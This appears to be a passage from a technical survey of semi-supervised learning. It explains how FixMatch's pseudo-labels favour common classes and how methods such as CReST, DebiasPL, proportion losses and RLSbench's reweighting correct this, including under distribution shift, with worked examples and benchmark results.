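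Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, measured the bias in FixMatch. They cut CIFAR-10 so that the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest 50, and kept the labels of one image in ten, which left five labelled images in the smallest class. On a balanced test set, FixMatch had a recall of 98.5% on the largest class and 8.4% on the smallest, but its precision on the smallest class was 97.7%. Three older algorithms showed the same pattern. Repeatedly adding all of FixMatch's pseudo-labels to the labelled set and retraining didn't improve accuracy.

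The precision figure overstates precision on the unlabelled data, because a balanced test set contains relatively few images of the common classes that the model could mistake for the rare one. Given 100 test photographs of each class, the classifier in the example would label 40 of the B photographs correctly and mistake one A photograph for B. Its precision on B would be 98%, compared with 82% on the unlabelled photographs.

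### Skewed pseudo-labels from balanced data

The loop can start even if every class is equally common. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, trained FixMatch on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset with four labels per class. Its average predictions strongly favoured some classes, most of all early in training. They attribute much of this to classes that look alike. Errors between two similar classes tend to go mostly in one direction, which makes the totals uneven. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, but labelled fewer planes as ships.

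CLIP, the pre-trained model that matches images with text, has the same problem on ImageNet. It assigned more than 3,500 photographs to one class, about three times as many as the class contains. The classes it predicted least often tended to be those whose average image features were closest to those of other classes. Wang and colleagues report that raising the confidence threshold can make the distribution more skewed.

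They then used CLIP's confident predictions as the labelled set for FixMatch, with no human labels. Accuracy on ImageNet was 55.7%, lower than the 59.6% that CLIP reaches without further training.

### When unlabelled data help the rare classes

Yang and Xu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, came to a more favourable view of pseudo-labels. Their theory describes each input by a single number, which follows a bell curve around $\mu_A$ in one class and around $\mu_B$ in the other. The best boundary for a balanced test is the midpoint between the two means. To estimate it, they average the inputs with each pseudo-label and take the midpoint of the two averages. With enough unlabelled data, the estimate comes close to

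$$\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2}(\mu_B-\mu_A),$$

where $\Delta$ is the precision of the B labels minus the precision of the A labels. In the example these are 82% and 94%, so $\Delta$ is $-0.12$. If A is centred on 0 and B on 1, the boundary lands at 0.44 instead of 0.5, which slightly favours the rare class.

The 19:1 ratio makes the estimate of this boundary noisier but doesn't shift it, because the two averages have equal weight however many images each contains. One term in the noise depends on $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of pseudo-labels for A and B. This is about 47 for 951 and 49 pseudo-labels, and 250 for 500 of each. More unlabelled data reduce the noise but don't remove the shift caused by $\Delta$.

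The theorem is optimistic because it assumes that a wrongly labelled example is a random member of the other class. A real classifier mislabels mostly the examples near its boundary, and a student can learn that pattern of errors.

In their experiments, Yang and Xu kept all the labels of imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), added five times as many unlabelled images, pseudo-labelled them once and trained a new model. The table gives test errors when the largest labelled class was 100 times the size of the smallest:

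| Imbalance of the unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No unlabelled data | 29.64% | 19.98% |
| Balanced | 17.48% | 13.02% |
| 50:1 | 18.42% | 13.73% |
| 100:1 | 18.74% | 14.65% |
| 200:1 | 20.06% | 15.04% |

Unlabelled data helped even when they were twice as imbalanced as the labelled data. At an imbalance of 50:1, the rare classes gained most. Consistency methods did better still. On CIFAR-10, with the labelled and unlabelled data both imbalanced at 100:1, VAT reduced the error to 17.93% and Mean Teacher to 16.52%.

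The unlabelled images were unusually suitable, though. For CIFAR-10, Yang and Xu trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and used its confidence to select images from a much larger collection, so the class of each image is fairly clear. When they mixed in images from outside the ten classes, unlabelled data helped only if about 60% or more of the images were relevant. At 60%, the relevant images also had to be no more imbalanced than the labelled data, which had a ratio of 50:1. Yang and Xu warn that medical records may fail both conditions, because positive cases are rare and other diseases can look similar.

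Their task was also easier than the one FixMatch failed at, because the smallest CIFAR-10 class had 50 labelled images, ten times as many as in the *CReST* experiment. The first model therefore probably recognised far more of that class's images.

### Groups that start ahead gain more

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, looked at how the gains from unlabelled data divide among classes and other groups. For each group they compute a benefit ratio,

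$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{base}}},$$

where the accuracies come from semi-supervised training, from training on the labelled examples alone, and from training with true labels for everything. It has the same form as the share of the performance gap that Burns and colleagues measured for strong students of weak teachers. A negative ratio means that the unlabelled data harmed the group.

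Their theory covers a model that labels the unlabelled data once and a student that learns those labels. The bound on the student's error adds the share of wrong pseudo-labels to a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. More data therefore reduce one term, while wrong labels add to the other. Comparing this bound with the one for labels alone gives an approximate benefit ratio,

$$\widehat{\text{BR}} = 1 - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\log(4/\delta)/N_L} - \sqrt{2\log(4/\delta)/N}},$$

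where $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels in the group, $N_L$ its number of labelled examples, $N$ its total number of examples and $1-\delta$ the probability with which the bounds hold. With 100 labelled examples, 10,000 in total and $\delta = 0.05$, the denominator is 0.27. A group with 10% wrong labels then has a ratio of 0.62, and one with 40% wrong has a ratio of $-0.50$.

The formula compares two worst-case bounds, so its exact values mean little. It also leaves out the correction described by the expansion theorem, in which a consistent student overrides wrong labels. But the experimental results matched the predicted direction. On CIFAR-10 and a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, with equal numbers of examples per class, classes with higher accuracy before training on unlabelled data tended to have higher benefit ratios. With 25 labels per class in half of the CIFAR-10 classes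 and 12 per class in the others, training with MixMatch reduced accuracy on dogs, which was already low.

Zhu and colleagues also trained text classifiers to recognise toxic comments and measured the benefit separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Asian, Black, Latino or white people.

| Training data | Range of benefit ratios | Groups harmed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, natural mix | −14% to 29% | 3 |
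| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | −11% to 34% | 2 |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | −7% to 41% | 1 |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 4% to 25% | 0 |

Balancing the data reduced the number of harmed groups but changed which ones they were. Non-toxic comments mentioning white people had the highest ratio with the natural mix, at 29%, and the lowest after full balancing, at −7%. Balancing the unlabelled data also requires knowing each comment's group, which in practice may be as hard to find out as its label.

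### Correcting the scores

A direct remedy is to change the model's class probabilities before using them. Let $p_y$ be the model's probability for class $y$, $\pi_y$ the share of that class in the labelled data, and $\hat p_y$ a running average of the model's predictions for that class on unlabelled data.

Logit adjustment divides each class's probability by $\pi_y$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as subtracting $\log \pi_y$ from the class's logit, the score that the network turns into a probability. It undoes the effect of class frequency in Bayes' rule. Researchers often apply it after training, which can improve the final predictions but is too late to change the pseudo-labels. It also corrects only for the imbalance in the labelled data, 9:1 in the example, and not for what the pseudo-labels add to it.

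Distribution alignment, which Berthelot and colleagues used in ReMixMatch, adjusts the pseudo-labels during training. It multiplies each probability by $\pi_y/\hat p_y$, so a class that the model predicts less often than it should gets a higher probability. The aim is to restore the 9:1 ratio, not to make the classes equal. Wei and colleagues make the target more balanced by raising each $\pi_y$ to a power $t$ between 0 and 1. With $t = 0.5$, 9:1 becomes 3:1.

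Wang and colleagues' method, DebiasPL, divides by $\hat p_y^{\lambda}$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ and does not use $\pi_y$ at all. Suppose the classes have shares of 90% and 10%, the average prediction is 95% and 5%, and the model gives one photograph a probability of 20% for B:

| Correction | New probabilities are proportional to | B in this example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $p_y$ | 20% |
| Distribution alignment | $p_y\,\pi_y/\hat p_y$ | 35% |
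| DebiasPL | $p_y/\hat p_y^{0.5}$ | 52% |
| Distribution alignment, softened | $p_y\,\pi_y^{0.5}/\hat p_y$ | 61% |
| Logit adjustment | $p_y/\pi_y$ | 69% |

None of these would reach FixMatch's threshold of 0.95, so the photograph wouldn't receive a pseudo-label yet. The correction matters for photographs the model is already fairly confident about.

DebiasPL also changes the loss on the strongly augmented copy by adding $\lambda \log \hat p_y$ to each class's score. This lowers the scores of rarely predicted classes most, so the network has to separate such a class from the others by a wider margin to fit a pseudo-label for it.

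This combination doesn't need the class proportions, but its formula pushes down any class the model predicts often, whether the model overpredicts that class or the class really is common. That suits a balanced test set, which Wang and colleagues used, but it could overcorrect if the classes appeared in their natural proportions when the model was deployed.

On balanced CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, DebiasPL raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 94.6%. Correcting the pseudo-labels without adding the new margins gave 93.3%. When CLIP supplied the labels for ImageNet, DebiasPL raised accuracy from 55.7% to 68.3%. On CIFAR-10 with a 200:1 imbalance in the labelled images, it raised FixMatch's accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4% when the unlabelled images were equally imbalanced, and from 72.1% to 83.5% when they were balanced.

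DARP (2020) takes an estimate of the true class proportions and adjusts the pseudo-labels to match it by solving an optimisation problem. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a third of the images labelled and a 100:1 imbalance, it raised FixMatch from 71.5% to 75.5%.

### Keeping more of the rare-class labels

CReST changes which pseudo-labels enter the next round and leaves the labels themselves alone. Since the few labels for rare classes are mostly right, it keeps all of those for the rarest class and discards many for the common ones. The steps are:

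1. Train FixMatch on the labelled and unlabelled images.
2. Pseudo-label every unlabelled image.
3. For each class, keep a fixed share of its pseudo-labels, starting with the most confident.
4. Add these to the original labelled set and train again.

With $L$ classes ordered from largest to smallest and $N_l$ labelled images in class $l$, the share it keeps is

$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

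The subscript reverses the class order, so the largest class gets the ratio of the smallest class to the largest. In the example with $\alpha = 1/3$, CReST keeps all 49 labels for B and $(1/9)^{1/3} = 48\%$ of the 951 for A, or 457. This lowers the ratio of A labels to B labels from 19:1 to about 9:1. With $\alpha = 1$ it would keep 106 labels for A, a ratio of about 2:1.

A large $\alpha$ can reverse the bias. With $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, recall on the smallest class rose from 55.0% in the tenth round to 71.1% in the last, but most other classes got worse and average accuracy fell by 3.0 points.

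An extended version, CReST+, adds distribution alignment and lowers $t$ from 1 to 0.5 over the rounds. Softening the target at the start would produce more labels for rare classes while the model is still poor at recognising them, reducing the high precision the method depends on.

All results below are for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100:1 and 10% of the images labelled. Wang and colleagues measured DebiasPL, and Wei and colleagues measured the rest.

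| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.3% |
| with distribution alignment | 69.7% |
| with logit adjustment after training | 70.4% |
| with softened distribution alignment | 73.6% |
| with CReST | 74.8% |
| with CReST+ | 78.1% |
| with DebiasPL | 79.2% |
| with CReST+, then logit adjustment | 81.2% |

On one choice of labelled images, CReST+ raised recall on the smallest class from 7.2% to 70.8%, while recall on the largest fell from 98.7% to 93.8%. On a version of ImageNet with 127 classes, where the largest class is 286 times the size of the smallest, CReST+ raised average recall from 65.8% to 73.7%. This is close to the 75.8% that Wei and colleagues got by training with every label.

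CReST calculates its sampling rates from the labelled data, and Wei and colleagues assume that the unlabelled data have roughly the same class proportions. A class that is rare in the labelled data but common in the unlabelled data would still get a high sampling rate.

### A loss on class proportions

Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, make the same assumption about proportions but put the correction into the loss. For each batch of unlabelled images they average the model's predictions, giving $\bar p_y$, and add a weighted penalty to the usual FixMatch loss:

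$$L_{\text{prop}} = -\sum_y \pi_y \log \bar p_y .$$

The penalty is smallest when the batch average equals the labelled proportions. With $\pi = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $\bar p = (0.95, 0.05)$, raising the average for B lowers the loss at a rate of $0.1/0.05 = 2$, and raising the average for A lowers it at $0.9/0.95 \approx 0.95$. Distribution alignment would multiply the probabilities by these same factors, but here they influence the network directly, including through images below the confidence threshold.

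A batch rarely has exactly the same proportions as the whole dataset. If 10% of the images in the dataset are Bs, a random batch of 448 will usually contain between 32 and 58 of them. A model that had to match 10% in every batch could fit the wrong proportions, so Akiba and colleagues draw a new target for each batch, with the variation that random sampling would produce.

They tested the loss on CIFAR-10, always with nine labelled images in the smallest class:

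| Imbalance, share labelled | FixMatch | with DARP | with CReST+ | with proportion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1, 2% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| 20:1, 4% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| 50:1, 10% | 74.5% | 74.3% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| 100:1, 20% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

The proportion loss did best when labels were fewest, and CReST+ did best when the imbalance was greatest, though some differences were small. With the fewest labels, adding the proportion loss to ReMixMatch raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.1%, even though ReMixMatch already includes distribution alignment.

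The comparison relies on more labels than the size of the training set suggests. Akiba and colleagues used a balanced set of 5,000 labelled images to choose the penalty weight and the final version of each model. In the first setting, that is more than ten times the roughly 370 labelled images used for training. They acknowledge that the method may work less well if the class proportions differ between the labelled and unlabelled data.

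### If the unlabelled proportions are different

Several newer methods drop the assumption of matching proportions. Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, describes one of them, SelMix, which fine-tunes a pre-trained model to optimise a chosen measure, such as recall on the worst class.

Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, first estimate the class proportions of the unlabelled data. They train for several epochs, count the predicted classes and choose the nearest of five preset distributions: the same as the labelled data, uniform, reversed, bell-shaped or an inverted bell. Their method, SC-SSL, then trains three classifiers on one shared network. The first is an ordinary FixMatch classifier, the second gives the final predictions, and the third is used only to improve the shared features for the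 rarer half of the classes.

The third classifier accepts pseudo-labels for these classes at a much lower confidence than the second. If the unlabelled data have the same strong imbalance as the labelled data, the initial threshold for the rarer half is 0.75 in the third classifier and 0.95 in the second. If the order of the classes is reversed, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.75. Tian and colleagues justify accepting so many doubtful labels with the expansion theorem, but set the expansion factor by hand for each shape rather than measuring it.

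The final classifier also learns a fixed amount for each class, which it adds to that class's score regardless of the image. SC-SSL removes these amounts at test time, on the view that they reflect bias left over from training.

The main competitors were ACR, which also uses preset shapes, and CPE, which trains several classifiers for different class proportions. On imbalanced CIFAR-10 with the larger of two labelled sets, the results were:

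| Unlabelled proportions | FixMatch | ACR | CPE | SC-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as labelled | 76.5% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Uniform | 81.5% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Reversed | 68.9% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 90.0% |

FixMatch did worse with reversed proportions than with matching ones, although reversed proportions should help by supplying many unlabelled images of the classes with few labels. Presumably it gave many of these images the labels of common classes. All three corrected methods did better with reversed proportions than with matching ones. So did CReST with logit adjustment (85.9% against 79.5%), even though reversed proportions violate its assumption.

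On the 127-class version of ImageNet, shrunk to 64 pixels, SC-SSL reached 69.4%, compared with 67.2% for the best competitor and 44.0% for FixMatch. On STL-10, where the class proportions of the unlabelled images are unknown, it scored 79.3% in the easier of two settings, compared with 76.9% for ACR.

Choosing the wrong shape lowers accuracy, which fell from 86.5% to 84.1% when Tian and colleagues used the expansion factor for reversed proportions on data with matching ones. The benchmark runs also gave the method some help, since they weighted the loss by the known number of unlabelled images in each class. Apart from STL-10, these tests change the class proportions but keep the images much the same, whereas RLSbench, a benchmark of realistic shifts, changes both.

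### Measuring the pseudo-labeller's errors

The labelled data can also show how wrong the pseudo-labels are. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, have a fixed teacher label both datasets and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{true}} + \lambda\,\bigl(L^{\text{unlabelled}}_{\text{pseudo}} - L^{\text{labelled}}_{\text{pseudo}}\bigr).$$

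The first term is the ordinary loss on the true labels. The other two are losses on the teacher's labels, one for the unlabelled images and one for the labelled images. If both datasets come from the same distribution, these two terms have the same expected value, so the teacher's mistakes cancel on average.

We can estimate how common B is in the same way. Suppose that 10 of 100 labelled photographs show B, and the teacher labels 5 of the 100 as B. It also labels 49 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs as B, so the uncorrected estimate is 4.9%. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is $10\% + (4.9\% - 5\%) = 9.9\%$.

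The unlabelled data reduce the random error in each training step, as long as the teacher is good enough. If $r$ is the number of labelled examples divided by the number of unlabelled ones, $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of the gradient with true labels, and $\sigma_e^2$ a limit on the variance that the teacher's errors cause, the best weight under their bound is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

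With 100 unlabelled examples per labelled one, this is 0.89 if the teacher's errors have a ninth of the variance, and 0.50 if the two variances are equal. Nobody knows these variances in advance, so the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ at every step to make the combined gradient smaller. Shoham and colleagues prove that training then converges at nearly the same rate as with the best fixed weight.

Their experiments concern groups on which the teacher performs poorly, rather than class imbalance itself. In one, a network learned to estimate people's ages from about 700 labelled and 16,500 unlabelled photographs. The teacher had trained on about 800 people over 30 and between 10 and 800 younger ones. Compared with training on the true labels alone, ordinary training on the teacher's labels did worse and the corrected loss did better. In another, they distorted the photographs of dogs, cats and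 deer in CIFAR-10 but trained the teacher on undistorted images. The corrected loss gave the highest accuracy on the distorted classes and about the same as other methods on the rest.

This correction solves only part of the problem for a rare class. The corrected loss equals the ordinary average loss in expectation, so it still favours common classes. The correction is also noisy if the labelled set contains only a few examples of the rare class.

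Shoham and colleagues name as a key limitation the assumption that the labelled and unlabelled data share a distribution. The teacher in the example finds 40% of B and mislabels 1% of A as B. If half of the 1,000 unlabelled photographs showed B, it would label 205 photographs as B. The corrected estimate would then be $10\% + (20.5\% - 5\%) = 25.5\%$, which is wrong for both datasets.

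## FixMatch on realistic shifts and changing class proportions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers introduced the misleading feature or the class imbalance themselves. A new hospital or camera changes many things about the images at once, and often how common each class is, and usually nobody knows which features have become misleading.

### Noisy Student

Work at Google gave an early sign that self-training might make large image classifiers more robust. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher model on ImageNet's labelled photographs and used it to label images from a collection of 300 million. They dropped images with a predicted probability of 0.3 or less, kept at most 130,000 images per class, choosing those with the highest probabilities, and duplicated images in smaller classes until every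 class had 130,000.

In Noisy Student, the teacher labelled undistorted images. A student at least as large as the teacher then learned to predict the same labels on distorted copies, while dropout and stochastic depth (which skips random layers) added noise to the network. The student became the next teacher, and the best model came from three rounds. Unlike FixMatch, Noisy Student finishes training the teacher before it labels any images, and relabels them only between rounds.

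The table compares the final network, EfficientNet-L2, with the same architecture trained only on the labelled images. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs, and ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and fog. ImageNet-P measures how often small perturbations change the prediction, on a scale where an older network, AlexNet, scores 100.

| Test | Labels only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
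| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-P, flip rate | 23.7 | 12.2 |

The noise matters because a student given the same inputs as the teacher can copy the teacher's outputs and learn nothing more. With a smaller network, Noisy Student raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with noise on the unlabelled images, but only to 84.3% without it.

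The student seems to have corrected some mistakes by ignoring a spurious feature. For example, the network trained on labels alone took a dragonfly for a bullfrog, perhaps because of a lotus leaf on the water. But Xie and colleagues selected these examples, and the test sets don't record which misleading features an image contains. The student also trained on 81 million distinct images that the other network never saw, so the two networks differed in more than training method. A collection of that size probably includes many odd views and poor photographs, which could improve robustness whether or not the network stopped using any particular feature. Some of the training distortions also overlap slightly with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The experiments on noise measured only ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they don't show which part of the method made the network more robust.

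### New hospitals, regions and cameras

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested self-training on shifts that occur in practice. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, with and without tumours, from hospitals with different staining methods. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land from different years and regions, and iWildCam contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. The unlabelled images for Camelyon17 and FMoW came from the target hospital or period, while those for iWildCam came from cameras not used in the test.

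All methods used the same strong augmentation, including the one trained on labels alone. SwAV, a self-supervised method, trains a network to place two views of an image in the same cluster. Here it pre-trained the network on the unlabelled images, and the network was then trained on the labelled ones.

| Target data | Labels only | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 82.0% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
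| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| iWildCam, F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |

On Camelyon17, FixMatch was 11 points less accurate than training on labels alone at the new hospital, although it was slightly more accurate at the original hospitals (91.3% against 90.6%). Results varied by several points between runs, but an 11-point difference is unlikely to be chance. The same FixMatch code improved accuracy on DomainNet, a standard benchmark in which a model trained on photographs must recognise sketches, so success on one kind of shift does not reliably predict success on another.

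Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch does poorly because it updates its pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, when the network is still inaccurate. Noisy Student also uses pseudo-labels and strong augmentation but starts from a fully trained teacher. Comparing the two methods supports this explanation but can't confirm it, because they also differ in other ways.

The unlabelled images could have helped far more than they did with any method tested. Training on the true labels for these images gave 58.7% accuracy in the worst FMoW region and a score of 44.0 on iWildCam. The researchers had no suitable augmentations for text, so they used plain pseudo-labelling. On toxic comments, this barely changed worst-group accuracy (66.9% against 66.6%), though even true labels for the extra comments raised it only to 69.4%.

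### Pre-training first, then FixMatch

If FixMatch fails because its first pseudo-labels are poor, a better starting network should help. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues pre-trained networks with SwAV on unlabelled source and target images, trained them on the source labels, and then ran FixMatch with the same unlabelled target images.

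The experiments used eight benchmarks. Four come from the BREEDS collection, in which source and target show different kinds of the same broad class. For example, a classifier might have to recognise dogs from breeds it had never seen. The table shows target accuracy for four of the eight benchmarks and the average over all eight.

| Dataset | Labels only | FixMatch | SwAV | SwAV, then FixMatch |
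|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (from BREEDS) | 60.3% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| FMoW | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VisDA (rendered objects to real ones) | 20.9% | 38.0% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| Office-Home (four styles of picture) | 9.5% | 10.5% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| Average of all eight | 48.9% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 67.6% |

Combining SwAV and FixMatch beat the better of the two methods alone on every benchmark, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Without the shift, when all images came from the source and 10% of the labels were kept, FixMatch raised the average after SwAV only from 79.3% to 80.1%. The combination also needed the target images in pre-training. With SwAV on source images alone, adding FixMatch brought the average only to about the level of ordinary SwAV without FixMatch.

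Garg and colleagues explain the results with a small model close to the one Chen and colleagues used for coloured digits. An example of class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, has an invariant signal of $\gamma y$ and $d$ spurious numbers. In the source data all the spurious numbers equal $y$. In the target data they are independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The source classifier with the widest margin multiplies the signal by $\gamma$ and adds up the spurious numbers, so on the target data its accuracy is

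$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their example $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 20$, which gives 52%, barely better than guessing.

Self-training makes this classifier slightly worse. The loss is $\exp(-|\text{score}|)$, from Chen and colleagues' theory, again with weights of length 1. A classifier that uses only the invariant signal gives every example a score of $0.5$ or $-0.5$, for a loss of $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. One that uses only the spurious numbers has scores spread around zero with standard deviation 1, for an average loss of 0.52. The useless classifier therefore has the lower loss. If $\gamma$ were 1, the invariant classifier would have a loss of 0.37 and self-training could find it. In their theorem, self-training reaches nearly perfect accuracy when $\gamma$ is at least as large as $\sigma$, and ends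 near 50% accuracy when $\gamma$ is much smaller.

Pre-training changes this balance. In the model, an augmentation multiplies each number in the input by its own random factor between 0 and 1, and the network learns features that stay similar across two augmented copies. The target's spurious numbers are unrelated to one another, so rescaling them by different factors makes their sum differ between the copies. If these numbers vary strongly enough, the network amplifies the invariant signal relative to the spurious one. It can't remove the spurious numbers completely, because in the source data they all point the same way and rescaling doesn't cancel their sum.

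The network learns two useful features, one that still contains much of the spurious signal and one that is mostly invariant. A classifier trained on source labels relies almost entirely on the first. Its pseudo-labels on the target data are imperfect but much better than before, and self-training gradually moves the weight to the second feature. Without a shift, the labels come from the target distribution, so even a few of them lead the classifier to the right feature and self-training has little to correct.

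To check this account on real networks, Garg and colleagues froze each network and trained two linear classifiers on its features. The first, trained on target labels, measures how good the features could be, and the second, trained on source labels, measures how well a classifier transfers. Pre-training raised the first measure by about 14 points. Self-training hardly changed the first but clearly raised the second. These results match the model's predictions, but they don't show which features the classifiers stopped using.

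The small model also leaves out the risk that a deep network will memorise its own confident mistakes. This happened when a deep network was self-trained on similar artificial data without augmentation, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points. FixMatch's augmentations helped to prevent this. In the main experiments, every network was trained from random parameters, and source and target were assumed to have the same class proportions.

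### When class proportions change as well

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption about class proportions. It uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including Camelyon17, FMoW and hospital readmissions, to form 56 pairs of source and target data. Each pair has ten versions of the target data, two with the original class proportions and eight with random proportions that range from slightly to severely different. The source proportions stay the same, because developers can often choose their training data but not the data a model is used on.

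The comparison covered 13 approaches on the resulting 560 pairs. When class proportions stayed the same or changed mildly, adaptation methods often beat training on the source labels alone. Under the most severe changes, FixMatch and every other adaptation method except Noisy Student did worse on average than training on the source labels alone.

Imbalanced target data can make pseudo-labels for the rare class less accurate, even if the classifier recognises each class as well as before. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced source data recognises 80% of the target images in each of two classes, A and B. With 500 images of each class, 80% of its B labels are right. With 900 As and 100 Bs, it labels 180 As and 80 Bs as B, so only 31% of its B labels are right. This classifier predicts the rare class too often, whereas FixMatch predicted rare classes too seldom in the CReST experiments.

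Garg and colleagues' correction works with almost any adaptation method and doesn't require the true target proportions. It has two steps.

1. Before each pass through the data, pseudo-label the target images and sample equally from every predicted class. The source data are also balanced.
2. After training, estimate the true class proportions of the target data and multiply the classifier's probabilities by them.

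Sampling can't fully balance the data while the pseudo-labels are poor. In the example, the classifier predicts A for 740 images and B for 260. Sampling equally from these two groups raises the true share of B from 10% to only 17%, because most of the images predicted as B are actually As. If the classifier's accuracy improved to 95% on each class, the share would rise to 34%.

The second step needs an estimate that allows for the classifier's mistakes. One way is to measure its error rates on held-out source data and work backwards. If $p$ is the true share of B and the classifier predicts B for 26% of the target images, then

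$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.26,$$

so $p = 0.10$. The classifier has learned from balanced data, so its probabilities treat both classes as equally common. An image with a probability of 70% for B gets a weight of $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for B and $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for A, and its corrected probability of being B is 21%.

The estimate is exact only if the error rates are the same in both datasets, and a change in the images' appearance alters those rates. If the classifier recognised only 70% of the As in the target data, it would predict B for 35% of the images, and the same equation would give a share of 25%. Still, the two steps together often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than 0.5 points otherwise. Balanced sampling helped nearly all methods. Reweighting helped FixMatch under large changes but slightly harmed Noisy Student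 and Tent, the entropy-minimising method, when the change was small.

With both steps, FixMatch became the best method overall for images. For text, where Garg and colleagues used pseudo-labelling without augmentation, the best method was a classifier trained only on source labels and then reweighted. The corrected methods also beat three methods that other researchers had designed for this problem. Those three often did worse than source-only training under severe changes.

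These gains are in average accuracy on imbalanced target data, where common classes count most. Reweighting is meant to raise that average, even at the expense of rare classes. In the example, the final prediction is B only if the balanced classifier gives B a probability above 90%. Logit adjustment does the opposite and favours rare classes. The right correction depends on whether a missed tumour should count as a worse error than a false alarm, and average accuracy weights the two equally.

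RLSbench chooses settings more strictly than many earlier comparisons. Researchers sometimes tune a method on labelled target data that nobody would have in practice. Garg and colleagues used held-out source data instead, and found that using target labels just to decide when to stop training would have changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. RLSbench still simulates class proportions by random sampling, and a real change in proportions may come with changes in appearance that this sampling doesn't reproduce.

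### Does it still help large pre-trained models?

Self-training still helps large pre-trained models, but FixMatch in its original form often doesn't, partly because pre-training already provides much of the benefit. *PAS* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which the best pre-trained networks, without any target data, did better than the best adaptation methods. Adaptation could still improve a modern network, but no method was consistently best and some reduced accuracy. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also found that its method had the clearest advantage when training started from random parameters. A standard vision transformer pre-trained on a large labelled dataset scored higher than the method. The method combines contrastive learning with adversarial training rather than self-training, but its results are a reason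 not to assume that the 5-point gain from SwAV and FixMatch carries over to pre-trained networks.

The comparison of FixMatch and its successors on CLIP and DINOv2 by Zhang and colleagues included a direct test of whether a good start is enough. They first trained DINOv2 on the labels and then continued with SoftMatch, which weights pseudo-labels by confidence. On three datasets where labels alone had done better than SoftMatch, this still didn't help:

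| Dataset | Labels only | SoftMatch | Labels first, then SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 68.4% | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| Eye disease | 44.9% | 44.5% | 43.9% |
| Distance to vehicles | 54.0% | 27.9% | 50.1% |

Their simpler form of self-training succeeded only because several models voted on the pseudo-labels. With pseudo-labels from a single fine-tuned DINOv2 model, it averaged 52.9% over the benchmark, less than training on the labels alone. Voting among DINOv2 models fine-tuned in different ways added 3.8 points, and including CLIP models in the vote added another 4.5. However, the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, so these experiments don't test distribution shift.

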